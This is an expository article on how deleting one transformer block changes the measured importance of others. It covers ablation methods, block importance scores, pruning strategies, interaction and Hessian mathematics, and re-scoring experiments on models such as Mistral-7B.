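# Interdependence of transformer layers: how removing one block changes the measured importance of the others

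## Blocks, deletion and the scores used to rank layers

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's large language models. It is a stack of blocks (or layers) that share one design but have different learned weights. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 blocks.

Researchers often score each block by how much the model depends on it. Some want to prune the model, removing the least important blocks so that it runs faster and uses less memory. Others want to find where in the stack a given ability is located. The most direct way to score a block is to delete it and measure how much worse the model performs. Each score measures the effect of deleting one block alone, and these effects do not simply add up when several blocks are deleted. Deleting two blocks together can cause serious damage even if each looks dispensable on its own, and deleting one block can raise or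 lower another's score.

### The residual stream

A language model splits its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a long list of numbers) for each one. It then keeps a running vector at each token position, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each block computes something from the stream and adds the result back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything the blocks have added so far. The stream does no processing of its own, and Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel because blocks pass information to one another through it. After the last block, a final step turns the vector at each position into a probability for every possible next token.

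Each block has two halves, or sublayers. The attention sublayer moves information from one token position to another, and the MLP sublayer (for multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network) then works on each position separately. Write $x_l$ for the stream as it enters block $l$, and $f_l(x_l)$ for everything the two sublayers together add to it. Then

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + f_l(x_l).$$

Most current models also rescale a copy of the stream before passing it to each sublayer (the "pre-norm" design). This rescaling is part of $f_l$ and does not change the stream itself.

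Each block outputs a vector of the same length as its input, so a block can be deleted and the model will still run with no other change. Deleting block $l$ means passing its input $x_l$ directly to block $l+1$, so the formula becomes $x_{l+1} = x_l$.

It does not compute the same thing, however. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, unroll the formula over a model of $L$ blocks:

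$$x_L = x_0 + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} f_l(x_l).$$

The final vector is a sum with one term per block. Deleting a block removes its term and also changes the terms of later blocks, because each $f_l$ depends on what earlier blocks have added as well as on the original input $x_0$. After block $l$ is deleted, the next block computes $f_{l+1}(x_l)$ instead of $f_{l+1}(x_l + f_l(x_l))$, and its changed output alters the input of every block above it. Gromov and colleagues expected this kind of mismatch to be very damaging in general, and mild only where the stream changes slowly from one block to the next. In most of the models they examined, the deeper blocks came closest to that condition, except for the very last one.

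### Deletion and other ablations

Deletion is one kind of ablation, which means cancelling or replacing a component's output. The component may be a whole block, a sublayer, one of the parallel attention heads inside an attention sublayer, or a single unit.

Zero ablation sets a component's output to zeros. For a whole block this is the same as deletion, because $f_l$ drops out of the formula. Mean ablation substitutes the component's average output over some reference texts, so the component still adds what it usually adds but nothing specific to the current text. Resample ablation substitutes the component's output on a different, randomly drawn input. Activation patching also copies an output from another run, but the experimenter picks the other input to isolate one difference. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of running a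 model on "The Louvre is in", saving an activation, and writing it over the corresponding activation while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, the patched component carries information about the landmark.

Patching also works in the other direction, from an intact prompt into a corrupted one, but Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the two directions test different things. Corrupting a component shows whether the behaviour needs it, while restoring a component shows whether it is enough to bring the behaviour back. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves, for an idealised model, that patching any single component can flip a decision when ablating any single component does not.

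The replacement value also affects the score. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, argue that an ablation can do harm in two ways. It removes the information that the component carried, and the replacement value may pass false information to the components that use it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes zero as an arbitrary value rather than a neutral one, and according to *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), zeroing even an irrelevant component can give later components inputs outside their normal range. To measure the second kind of harm, Li and Janson searched for the constant that did the least damage when it replaced each component of GPT-2 small, on a task of completing sentences with the right person's name. For the median component, this constant did 11.1% as much damage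 as zero ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation, so most of the damage from zero ablation came from the replacement value rather than the lost information.

GPT-2 may be an unfavourable case. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared zero and mean ablation of small groups of units across several models. The accuracy drops from the two methods correlated at 0.988 or higher in the Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models. The correlation was 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2, where average activations often differ clearly from zero. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar agreement between the methods for five attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B. Performance on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell by 40.6 with zero ablation and by 36.3 with mean ablation.

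These comparisons concern units, heads and sublayers, and may not carry over to whole blocks. A block's deletion score mixes the loss of the information it provides with the disruption its absence causes in later blocks. This is a problem for working out what a block does, but not for pruning, because the pruned model will run without the block.

### Local scores

Importance scores for blocks fall into two families. Local scores compare what goes into a block with what comes out, and take no account of the model's answers. Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, introduced one called Block Influence:

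$$\mathrm{BI}_l = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{x_l \cdot x_{l+1}}{\lVert x_l\rVert\,\lVert x_{l+1}\rVert}\right]$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over token positions in a calibration set, the sample of text used to compute the scores. A block that barely changes the stream's direction gets a score near zero and counts as unimportant. Gromov and colleagues use a similar score, the angle between the two vectors divided by π. They compute it only at the last token, for single blocks and for runs of several consecutive blocks.

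*SimDiff* (2026) calls cosine distance a "widely accepted standard" for choosing which blocks to prune, but reports that relying on it alone can make some models collapse. Cosine distance is attractive mainly because it takes little compute, since one pass of the calibration texts through the intact model scores every block.

Deep blocks tend to get low scores partly because, in a pre-norm model, the stream vector grows longer as blocks add to it. If each addition stays about the same size, later blocks turn the vector through smaller angles. Suppose every block added a vector of the same length, at right angles to the stream. After $l$ additions, the next block's input and output would have a cosine similarity of $\sqrt{l/(l+1)}$. The second block would then score 0.29 and the thirty-first 0.016, although both added the same amount.

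Men and colleagues derive a bound of this form for randomly initialised models and take the high similarity as a sign that deep blocks do little. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, dispute that inference. They compared the streams of sixteen language models with an idealised case in which the blocks' updates are unrelated. In fifteen models, the states at different depths were more alike than accumulation alone would make them, and they traced most of the excess to correlations between different blocks' updates. Neither the accumulation nor the correlation shows that a block goes unused. Early and late blocks do differ in other ways. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models, blocks in the second half of the stack contribute much less relative to the stream than those in the first half,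 and that skipping them affects later computation and the output much less.

### Global scores

Global scores come from running the model without the block and examining its final output. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Shortened LLaMA*, score block $n$ by the perplexity of the model that remains:

$$\mathrm{PPL}_n = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_{-n}(w_k \mid w_{<k})\right)$$

Here $w_1,\dots,w_K$ are the tokens of the calibration set, and $p_{-n}$ is the probability that the model without block $n$ assigns to each token, given the ones before it. The exponent is the average next-token loss. Lower perplexity is better; a model that always spread its probability evenly over ten candidates, one of them correct, would have a perplexity of 10. On passages from books, Men and colleagues measured a perplexity of 7.60 for the intact Llama 2 7B and 13.37 without its last block.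 Removing any one of most of the middle and later blocks raised perplexity far less.

Another option is to compare the model's predicted probabilities with and without the block, a measure of output divergence that needs no correct answers. Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, prefer accuracy on a test, corrected for guessing:

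$$R_l = 1 - \frac{\max(A_{-l} - r,\,0)}{\max(A - r,\,0)}$$

$A$ is the accuracy of the intact model, $A_{-l}$ its accuracy without block $l$, and $r$ the accuracy of random guessing. On a test with four options, $r$ is 25%. If removing block $l$ lowers accuracy from 65% to 45%, the block scores 1 − 20/40 = 0.5. A score of 1 means accuracy drops to chance, and a negative score means the model does better without the block.

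The accuracy score takes more computation than cosine similarity. With $N$ blocks and $T$ calibration texts, it needs $N \times T$ passes through the model instead of $T$. Hinostroza and colleagues timed both while pruning a quarter of LLaMA-3-8B, recomputing the scores after each deletion. Cosine similarity took 8.64 minutes on average and accuracy took 4.6 hours. The accuracy score directly measures the damage from deleting a block, which cosine similarity often predicts poorly.

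A block's global score still depends on how the model is tested. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, deleted blocks from LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and measured the effect on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Only the earliest blocks seemed to matter much when they scored the models by the likelihood of the given options, but deleting middle and deep blocks also did substantial harm when the models had to write out their answers.

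### From scores to a pruned model

Men and colleagues run the calibration texts through the intact model, compute Block Influence for every block, sort the blocks by score, and delete as many as they want, starting with the lowest. Deleting 10 of the 40 blocks in Llama 2 13B lowered its MMLU score only from 55.0 to 52.2. The 7B model also kept most of its MMLU score after losing about a quarter of its parameters in the same way, but its score on XSum, a summarising task, fell from 19.40 to 0.67.

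One-shot pruning scores all blocks once and deletes the lowest-scoring ones together. Kim and colleagues prune this way, using perplexity as the score. Iterative pruning, used in *SLEB* (Song, Oh and colleagues, 2024), deletes only the lowest-scoring block, scores the remaining blocks again in the shortened model, and repeats. Removing 8 of 32 blocks this way takes 32 + 31 + … + 25 = 228 trial deletions, compared with 32 for the one-shot method. Kim and colleagues cite the extra computing time as a drawback. They also report that the choice of retraining method after pruning mattered more than the choice between one-shot and iterative pruning, especially when they removed a large share of the model. Gromov and colleagues delete a single run of consecutive blocks, choosing the one whose input and output are most alike, and then briefly fine-tune the model to "heal" it.

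One-shot pruning ranks blocks by their intact-model scores, each measured with all the other blocks in place, and assumes that these scores stay valid as blocks are removed. After the first deletion, the relevant measure for the second block is its conditional importance, the harm from removing it once the first is gone. The ranking is reliable if the two kinds of score put the blocks in the same order. It is certainly reliable under additivity, where the harm from removing several blocks equals the sum of their separate harms, because the $n$ lowest-scoring blocks are then the set of $n$ whose removal does the least total harm.

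Published figures allow a rough check of whether the effects of removing sublayers add up. In the last block of Llama 2 7B, according to Men and colleagues, perplexity rises by 0.05 without the attention sublayer, by 4.75 without the MLP, and by 5.77 without both, a fifth more than the sum. In *Attention Is All You Need But You Don't Need All Of It*, Tyukin, Dovonon and colleagues (2024) skipped sublayers throughout the last third of two Llama 2 models and averaged the results of four benchmarks. In the 13B model, skipping both attention and MLPs lowered the average by 13.1 points, compared with 12.0 for the sum of the separate losses. The corresponding figures for the 7B model were 12.2 and 12.7.

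Gaps of that size would seldom change a ranking. They may be larger between whole blocks, or when many blocks are removed at once. In their SLEB experiments, Song and colleagues saw a block's significance keep changing as they removed others. The size of the gaps determines whether a ranking of layers from the intact model helps predict which ones can be cut. It also determines whether an importance score describes a layer by itself or only when combined with a particular set of other layers.

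## Why the effects of separate deletions do not add: the mathematics

Write $D(S)$ for the harm from deleting a set $S$ of blocks, meaning the loss of the model without those blocks minus the loss of the intact model. $D(A)$ is then the intact-model score of block $A$, and $D(A,B)$ is the harm from deleting $A$ and $B$ together. The interaction between the two blocks is

$$I(A,B) = D(A,B) - D(A) - D(B).$$

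It is zero if the two effects add, positive if the joint deletion costs more than the sum, and negative if it costs less.

### Interaction and conditional importance

Once block $A$ has gone, the conditional importance of $B$ is

$$D(B \mid A) = D(A,B) - D(A) = D(B) + I(A,B).$$

So the interaction equals the amount by which deleting $A$ changes $B$'s score. The effects of deleting $A$ and $B$ therefore fail to add exactly when deleting $A$ changes the measured importance of $B$.

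Swapping $A$ and $B$ leaves the interaction the same, so deleting $B$ changes $A$'s score by the same amount as deleting $A$ changes $B$'s. This holds even when $A$ comes first, because $A$'s score depends on what the rest of the model, including $B$, does with $A$'s output. Deleting $B$ doesn't alter anything that $A$ computes in that case, since information in a transformer flows only forward.

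Deleting either of two components changes the other's score by the same amount, but the proportional changes can be very different. In the last block of Llama 2 7B, the interaction between the attention sublayer and the MLP is 0.97, based on perplexity figures from Men and colleagues. Deleting the MLP therefore raises the attention sublayer's score from 0.05 to 1.02, about twentyfold, while deleting attention raises the MLP's score by a fifth. The equality of the two amounts depends on measuring harm as a plain difference. If each score were a percentage of the current model's loss, the two changes would generally differ.

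### More than two blocks

Pairwise interactions may not be enough to describe the effect of deleting a larger set of blocks. For example, suppose three blocks supply the same information and any one of them is sufficient. Deleting one or two of them has no effect, but deleting all three has an effect of 1.0. Each block's individual score is zero and so is every pairwise interaction, so the whole effect comes from a three-way interaction.

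The Möbius transform keeps track of such terms. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) describes it as giving each subset its own effect, so that the value of a set is the sum of the effects of its subsets. For deletions,

$$\mu(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|} D(T), \qquad D(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} \mu(T),$$

where $|S|$ is the number of blocks in $S$ and $D(\emptyset) = 0$. For one block, $\mu$ is the ordinary score. For two it is the interaction defined above. For three it is

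$$D(A,B,C) - D(A,B) - D(A,C) - D(B,C) + D(A) + D(B) + D(C),$$

which is whatever remains after the scores and the pairwise interactions have explained as much as they can.

Conditional importance extends in the same way. Applied to blocks, a formula in *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) says that after deletion of a whole set $S$, the importance of another block $B$ is

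$$D(B \mid S) = D(B) + \sum_{\emptyset \neq T \subseteq S} \mu(T \cup \{B\}).$$

Only interactions that involve $B$ appear in the sum. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) use the same identity in *Conditional Co-Ablation* to find attention heads that start to matter only after other heads are removed.

The number of terms grows quickly with the number of deleted blocks. The effect of deleting eight blocks has 255 terms: eight individual scores, 28 pairwise interactions and 219 interactions among three or more blocks. One-shot pruning adds up the eight scores and leaves out the interactions. The sum is correct for every possible set of blocks only if all the interactions are zero. For a particular set, it can also be correct by chance if positive and negative interactions cancel.

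In *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) measured how much the ignored terms matter. They divided four models into groups of two neighbouring blocks and deleted every combination of up to six groups (up to four in the largest model). For each combination, they calculated the gap between the joint harm and the sum of the separate harms. They then compared the average gap with the average joint harm.

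| Model | Gap with two groups deleted | Gap at the largest number deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 21% | 50% (six groups) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 15% | 31% (six groups) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7% | 25% (six groups) |
| Qwen3-14B | 11% | 22% (four groups) |

When three groups were deleted, pairwise interactions explained 52% to 76% of the non-additivity, so a method that models every pair correctly can still miss the remaining 24% to 48%.

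### Linear blocks interact too

Interactions do not require anything nonlinear. Let the stream be a single number, and let block $A$ add $a$ times its input and block $B$ add $b$ times its input. Together they multiply the signal by

$$(1+a)(1+b) = 1 + a + b + ab.$$

Harm here means the drop in the output when the input is 1. With $a = b = 0.5$, the intact output is 2.25. Deleting either block leaves 1.5, a harm of 0.75. Deleting both leaves 1, a harm of 1.25. The separate harms sum to 1.5, so the interaction is 1.25 − 1.5 = −0.25. Once $A$ is deleted, the importance of $B$ falls from 0.75 to 0.5.

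The gap comes from the term $ab$, the part of the signal that passes through both blocks. Deleting either block removes this term, so the sum of the two scores counts it twice, but deleting both blocks removes it only once. In general the interaction is $-ab$, which is positive if one block amplifies the signal and the other shrinks it.

A third block with the same strength adds a three-way term. The intact output is now 3.375, and each block's score is 1.125. Each of the three pairwise interactions is −0.375, and the three-way term is +0.125. The three scores, the three pairwise interactions and the three-way term sum to 2.375, the harm from deleting all three blocks.

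The stream in a real model is a long vector, so the numbers $a$ and $b$ become matrices $M_A$ and $M_B$. For linear blocks, the output is $x + M_A x + M_B x + M_B M_A x$. The interaction comes from the last term, which is what block $B$ computes from block $A$'s addition to the stream. This term is zero if block $B$ does not respond to the directions in which block $A$ writes.

### Three patterns

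Here are three invented pairs of blocks, with harm measured as an increase in loss.

| Pair | $D(A)$ | $D(B)$ | $D(A,B)$ | $I(A,B)$ | $A$'s score without $B$ | $B$'s score without $A$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Writer $A$ and reader $B$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful block $A$ and corrector $B$ | −0.1 | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.4 | −0.5 | 0 |

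Duplicates do nearly the same job, so each looks dispensable while the other is present. A one-shot ranking would predict an effect of 0.2 for deleting both, a fifth of the true effect.

The writer block puts information into the residual stream that only the reader block uses. Removing either block makes that information unavailable or unused, so removing the other afterwards changes nothing. One-shot scoring rates both blocks as valuable and predicts a combined effect of 1.0, twice the true figure. After removing one of them, a pruner should usually remove the other too.

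The harmful block pushes the prediction the wrong way, and the corrector offsets most of the damage. Deleting the harmful block alone lowers the loss slightly. The corrector then has nothing to correct, so its score falls from 0.4 to zero. If the corrector is deleted first, the harmful block does its full damage, and removing it improves the loss by 0.5.

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) reports negative interactions in GPT-2 small between attention heads that pass on positional information and the heads that use it, in all 36 pairs tested. It also reports that one backup head's effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 after the heads it backs up were ablated.

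Interactions between groups of whole blocks can also be positive or negative. Su and colleagues call a group critical if deleting it alone more than doubles perplexity. Each model had three to five critical groups, usually the earliest ones. Interactions between critical groups were large and negative, because the loss rises little further once the model has failed. Among the other groups, interactions were positive on average and shrank with distance, approaching zero beyond about ten blocks. They remained under mean ablation, so they came from the lost computation rather than the absence of a constant offset.

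The sign of an interaction does not identify its cause. The value may be negative because one block reads what the other writes, because one block corrects harm done by the other, or because the model's performance is already near its floor. A positive value can arise when two blocks do the same job, but also when they make different contributions to the same answer.

### Curvature

Most of a transformer is nonlinear, and calculus shows what this adds. Multiply the output of block $A$ by $1 - t_A$ and the output of block $B$ by $1 - t_B$, so that moving $t_A$ or $t_B$ from 0 to 1 gradually deletes the block. Let $L(t_A, t_B)$ be the loss. Then

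$$I(A,B) = L(1,1) - L(1,0) - L(0,1) + L(0,0) = \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial t_A\,\partial t_B}\,dt_A\,dt_B.$$

The mixed second derivative measures how much the effect of turning down $B$ changes as $A$ is turned down. If $L$ is smooth, integrating this derivative over the square gives the interaction exactly.

To see what goes into the derivative, suppose $B$ comes directly after $A$. Let $u$ be the output of $A$ and $w$ the output of $B$. Let $J$ be the matrix of slopes describing how $B$'s output responds to small changes in its input, and let $\Psi$ be the loss as a function of the stream after $B$. In the intact model,

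$$\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial t_A\,\partial t_B} = \nabla\Psi \cdot (Ju) + (u + Ju)^\top\,\nabla^2\Psi\;w.$$

The term with $\nabla\Psi$ comes from composition, because block $B$'s input includes block $A$'s output. This term gives the $-ab$ in the linear example. The term with $\nabla^2\Psi$ comes from curvature in everything after the two blocks, including the loss function. If the later computation is curved, removing $A$ moves the stream to a point where the same change from $B$ has a different effect. Two blocks can therefore interact even if $B$ does not respond to $A$'s output ($Ju = 0$), because later blocks process both contributions together.

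The curvature term grows with the size of both outputs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for activation patching. The interaction is at most the size of one change times the size of the other times the greatest curvature between them. This is one reason to expect small interactions between blocks that add little to the stream, although many small additions can still matter together.

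Computing the full integral is rarely practical, so a common shortcut uses only the derivatives at the intact model. Let $g_i$ be the slope of the loss as block $i$ begins to fade, and let $H$ be the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives. To second order,

$$D(S) \approx \sum_{i \in S}\left(g_i + \tfrac{1}{2}H_{ii}\right) + \sum_{\substack{i<j\\ i,j \in S}} H_{ij}.$$

Each diagonal entry belongs to one block's score and each off-diagonal entry $H_{ij}$ approximates an interaction. Three-way and larger interactions disappear entirely.

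The shortcut can even give an interaction the wrong sign. Suppose block $A$ writes a feature and block $B$ passes it on, so that the feature's strength at the output is $(1-t_A)(1-t_B)$, and let the harm be half the square of its shortfall from full strength. Deleting either block, or both, causes a harm of 0.5, as for the writer and reader in the table, so the true interaction is −0.5. But the mixed derivative at the intact model is +1, so the shortcut predicts a joint harm of $0.5 + 0.5 + 1 = 2$.

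The full integral shows where the error comes from. Curvature contributes +0.25 to the interaction and composition contributes −0.75. The composition term is zero in the intact model because the harm has zero slope when the feature is at full strength. The term becomes important only as the blocks are scaled down, so derivatives at the starting point miss it. Deleting a whole block is a large step, and the Hessian may not describe it well.

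### The Hessian in pruning

Researchers met the same problem when pruning individual weights from much smaller networks. In *Optimal Brain Damage* (1989), Le Cun, Denker and Solla wanted to delete the weights whose removal would raise the error least. For their network of about 2,600 adjustable weights, the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the error, had 6.5 million entries, too many to compute. They kept only the diagonal and scored each weight $u_k$ by $\tfrac{1}{2}h_{kk}u_k^2$, where $h_{kk}$ is the second derivative of the error with respect to that weight.

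This approximation explicitly assumes that deleting several weights together raises the error by the sum of the increases from deleting each one alone. Le Cun and colleagues also assumed that training had reached a minimum of the error, where the first-order terms vanish, and that the error was nearly quadratic. They tested the result on a network that reads handwritten digits. The predicted and actual errors agreed well up to about 800 deletions, around 30% of the weights, and then diverged. The researchers attributed the divergence to the missing off-diagonal terms, which become disproportionately important as deletions accumulate, and to higher-order terms from deleting larger weights.

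The first of those reasons holds because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of components. Deleting $n$ components involves $n$ individual effects but $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. Suppose deleting any one component alone raises the loss by 0.1, and each pair of deleted components adds another 0.01. With five deletions, the individual effects total 0.5 and the pairs add 0.1. With twenty, the individual effects total 2.0 and the pairs add 1.9. The effects can therefore nearly add for a few deletions but not for many, even if the interaction within each pair stays the same.

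Three years later, Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, reported that the Hessian was far from diagonal in every problem they had studied. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, uses the full matrix and adjusts the remaining weights after each deletion. The cost of deleting weight $w_q$ becomes

$$L_q = \frac{w_q^2}{2\,[H^{-1}]_{qq}}.$$

Suppose two weights both equal 1, and the Hessian has 1 on the diagonal and 0.9 off it. The diagonal method predicts that deleting one weight raises the loss by 0.5. If the other weight can adjust, the increase is only 0.095, because the adjustment compensates for most of the deletion. Deleting both raises the loss by 1.9, almost twice the sum of the diagonal scores.

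Hassibi and Stork compared the methods on a nine-weight network that had learned XOR, a function that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. In the example they show, Optimal Brain Damage removed a weight that the network needed, and further training could not restore the network's performance. Optimal Brain Surgeon removed a suitable weight for every starting point they tried. *The Combinatorial Brain Surgeon* (Yu, Serra and colleagues, 2022) extended the approach to choosing many weights to remove at once, since some weights cancel one another.

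Working with whole blocks keeps the Hessian small. In *LLM Compression by Block Removal with Constrained Binary Optimization*, Jansen, Rausch and colleagues (2026) put one adjustable multiplier on each block, so a model with 32 blocks needs a Hessian with only 1,024 entries. To estimate each entry, they take the slopes of the loss with respect to two multipliers and average the product of those slopes over calibration texts. They leave out the first-order term because including it made their results worse, and they describe that choice as entirely empirical. They use the physics term "mean-field" for methods that ignore interactions and score each block as if the others formed a fixed background.

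Gong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *CoCurve*, use the same expansion for attention heads and groups of MLP units. They measure harm by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. This divergence is zero at the intact model and cannot be lower, so its first-order slopes vanish. After removal of a set $S$, the approximate cost of also removing unit $u$ is

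$$\tfrac{1}{2}H_{uu} + \sum_{v \in S} H_{uv}.$$

This is the conditional-importance formula without the interactions among three or more removals. An entry $H_{uv}$ is positive when the two removals push the model's predictions in the same direction, and negative when their effects partly cancel. Gong and colleagues estimate the entries by comparing the changes from separate removals. For an 8-billion-parameter model, this takes 768 ablations, whereas ablating every pair would take 294,528.

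A backup component that does nothing in the intact model produces no change when removed alone, so this estimate gives it zero interaction with every other component, including the one it backs up. Measuring removals one at a time also cannot show that a component becomes useless when the component whose output it reads is removed. Gong and colleagues partly guard against such errors by measuring the divergence of several candidate pruned models before choosing one.

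Their interaction estimates are still useful. When they removed units with low individual scores but strong estimated interactions, performance fell in 19 of 20 groups of capabilities, by as much as 23.7 points. Based on individual scores alone, those units would have seemed safe to remove.

### Interactions within a block and across blocks

*Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (Khemais, 2026) separates errors that arise inside a block from those that arise between blocks. It analyzes weight edits that remove all or part of the output of attention heads and MLPs. It measures performance as the difference between the logits, or raw scores, that a model gives to two possible next tokens.

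The simplest prediction takes what each edited component contributed in the intact model and subtracts it from the final score. Write $s_{\text{pred}}$ for that prediction and $s_{\text{true}}$ for the score of the edited model. Khemais shows that

$$s_{\text{true}} - s_{\text{pred}} = \sum_l \Delta_l + R_\times.$$

Each $\Delta_l$ is the error in predicting the effect of the edits to block $l$ alone. The cross-layer remainder $R_\times$ is the error left after measuring each block's effect correctly and adding the effects together. If harm is the fall in the score, then for two blocks this remainder is the interaction with its sign reversed, $R_\times = -I(A,B)$.

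The same-block error arises because the MLP reads the stream after the attention sublayer has written to it. If an edit removes a vector $\eta$ from the attention output, the MLP receives $r - \eta$ instead of $r$, and its output changes. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, the companion paper by the same author, gives a formula for this change. The main part of the change is proportional to $\eta$, and the rest is at most a constant times $\lVert\eta\rVert^2$. Khemais later derived the constant from the trained weights, but it was 650 to 2,400 times larger than the largest curvature found by sampling, so the bound gives the error's scaling but not its size.

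Editing only the MLP leaves the MLP's input unchanged, so Khemais concludes that the same-block error is zero at any depth. This follows if the prediction includes later blocks' responses to the edit. If the prediction counts only the MLP's direct contribution to the final score, the error is certain to be zero only in the last block.

Neither point affects interactions between whole deleted blocks. A deleted block has no MLP output left to distort, and its measured score $D(A)$ already includes every later block's response to its absence. Whether the scores of whole blocks add depends only on $R_\times$.

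Khemais measured both kinds of error in five small transformers of four blocks each, trained on an artificial task. The 18 combinations of edits that touched at least two blocks were each tested on 80 pairs of inputs. The summed same-block errors had a median size of 0.31 logits, and the cross-layer remainder had a median size of 0.59. The two often cancelled, so the median total error was 0.30, and a small total error can occur even when interactions are large. In one case with heads edited in two different blocks, the same-block errors had a median of 3.85 and the total had a median of 0.11.

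The remainder has an exact formula, the double integral given earlier with the logit difference in place of the loss. Putting a useful limit on it is harder. A change made in one block must pass through every block in between before it reaches the second edited block, so the limit depends on how much each of them can amplify the change. The companion paper supplies a bound for the MLP half of a block, and Khemais derives one for attention. For a head that gives attention weight $p_j$ to an earlier position $j$, a small change in the normalised input $u_j$ at that position changes the head's output $a$ by at most the following factor:

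$$\left\lVert\frac{\partial a}{\partial u_j}\right\rVert \le p_j\left(\lVert W_V\rVert + \lVert v_j - a\rVert\,\frac{\lVert W_K\rVert\,\lVert q\rVert}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right).$$

Here $v_j$ is the vector the head copies from position $j$, and $q$ is the query, the vector it compares with each position to decide where to attend. $W_V$ and $W_K$ are weight matrices, and $d_h$ is the length of the query. Double bars around a matrix mean the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The part with $W_V$ covers the change in what the head copies, and the other part covers the change in where it attends. Both are small if the head attends only weakly to position $j$.

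Khemais checked the bound at twelve sites in Qwen2.5-1.5B (six heads at two positions each), with 24 random changes per site. No measured response exceeded the bound, which was 12 to 111 times larger than the response, with a median of 71. Some of that gap may come from the test, because a few random directions in a 1,536-dimensional space are unlikely to include the one to which the head is most sensitive. A version of the bound computed from the weights alone was looser still, by a median factor of 170,000.

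These results cover one changed position and one attention layer. Deleting a block changes every position, and the effect may pass through many layers. Bounding the effect across several layers means multiplying the bounds for each layer, which also multiplies their overestimates. If the bounds for five intervening layers each overestimated the response 71-fold, the combined bound would be about 1.8 billion times too large. Khemais did not test a combined bound, and there is no useful theoretical limit on the size of the cross-layer remainder.

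The sign of the interaction is no easier to predict. It depends on how the removed output of the earlier block has been transformed by the time it reaches the later block, and on how the later block responds to that change. The two separate scores don't measure either of these. Khemais measured the interaction for three pairs of a head and an MLP from different blocks of Qwen2.5-1.5B, on a task of completing sentences with the right name. The interaction was 7%, 12% and 33% of the sum of the sizes of the separate effects. A simple rule that predicted its sign from the sum of the two effects was right for two of the three pairs.

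## Scoring every block again after each deletion

The most direct way to observe interactions between blocks is to delete one, score the others again, and compare their new scores with the old ones. The new scores measure conditional importance.

Hinostroza and colleagues applied this procedure to Mistral-7B, which has 32 blocks. At each step they computed an accuracy score for every remaining block, based on how often the model correctly predicts the last token of a text, and deleted the lowest-scoring block. They stopped when a quarter of the blocks were gone. They ran the procedure separately on four text collections: MathInstruct (maths problems with worked solutions), CodeAlpaca (programming tasks), C4 (web pages) and LIMA (general questions and answers).

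### How the scores changed

On MathInstruct, several blocks of the intact model had negative scores, meaning that the model did better without them. Deleting block 23, which had the lowest score, raised accuracy by about 25%, and several of the other harmful blocks then became neutral or useful. In the terms of the previous section, their interactions with block 23 are positive, because deleting one of them along with block 23 helps less than the separate gains would suggest. Hinostroza and colleagues conclude that these blocks were harmful only in combination with block 23. The deletions may instead fix many of the same wrong answers, so that little is left to fix after the first.

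Block 17 was moderately important at the start and became highly important once later blocks were deleted. Because those blocks come after block 17, deleting them left its output unchanged but made the final answer depend on it more.

The measured importance of block 31, near the end of the stack, fell after block 23 was deleted. Hinostroza and colleagues speculate that block 31 had been correcting harm done by block 23 and had less to correct afterwards. The drop is consistent with this explanation, but a negative interaction could have other causes. Comparing what block 31 adds to the residual stream with and without block 23 would test the explanation.

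The results were different on the other datasets. On CodeAlpaca, no block had a negative score at the start, and the scores stayed fairly stable through the early deletions. On C4 and LIMA, scores rose and fell as more blocks were deleted. Block 20 became more important on both, which may be a coincidence. Block 1 was one of the few blocks whose score stayed constant.

The starting scores also differed between datasets. Deleting block 23 raised accuracy on MathInstruct but lowered it by about 6% on CodeAlpaca. In another model, OLMo, deleting block 14 lowered accuracy by about 41% on MathInstruct and 1% on CodeAlpaca. A block's accuracy score therefore depends on the task as well as on which other blocks are present.

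### The denominator of the score

These changes could come partly from the formula. The accuracy score is the accuracy without a block divided by the accuracy of the "full model", with both corrected for guessing. Hinostroza and colleagues do not specify whether the full model is still the original or the current, shortened model once deletions begin. Either choice can change a block's score even if the block does not interact with the deleted one.

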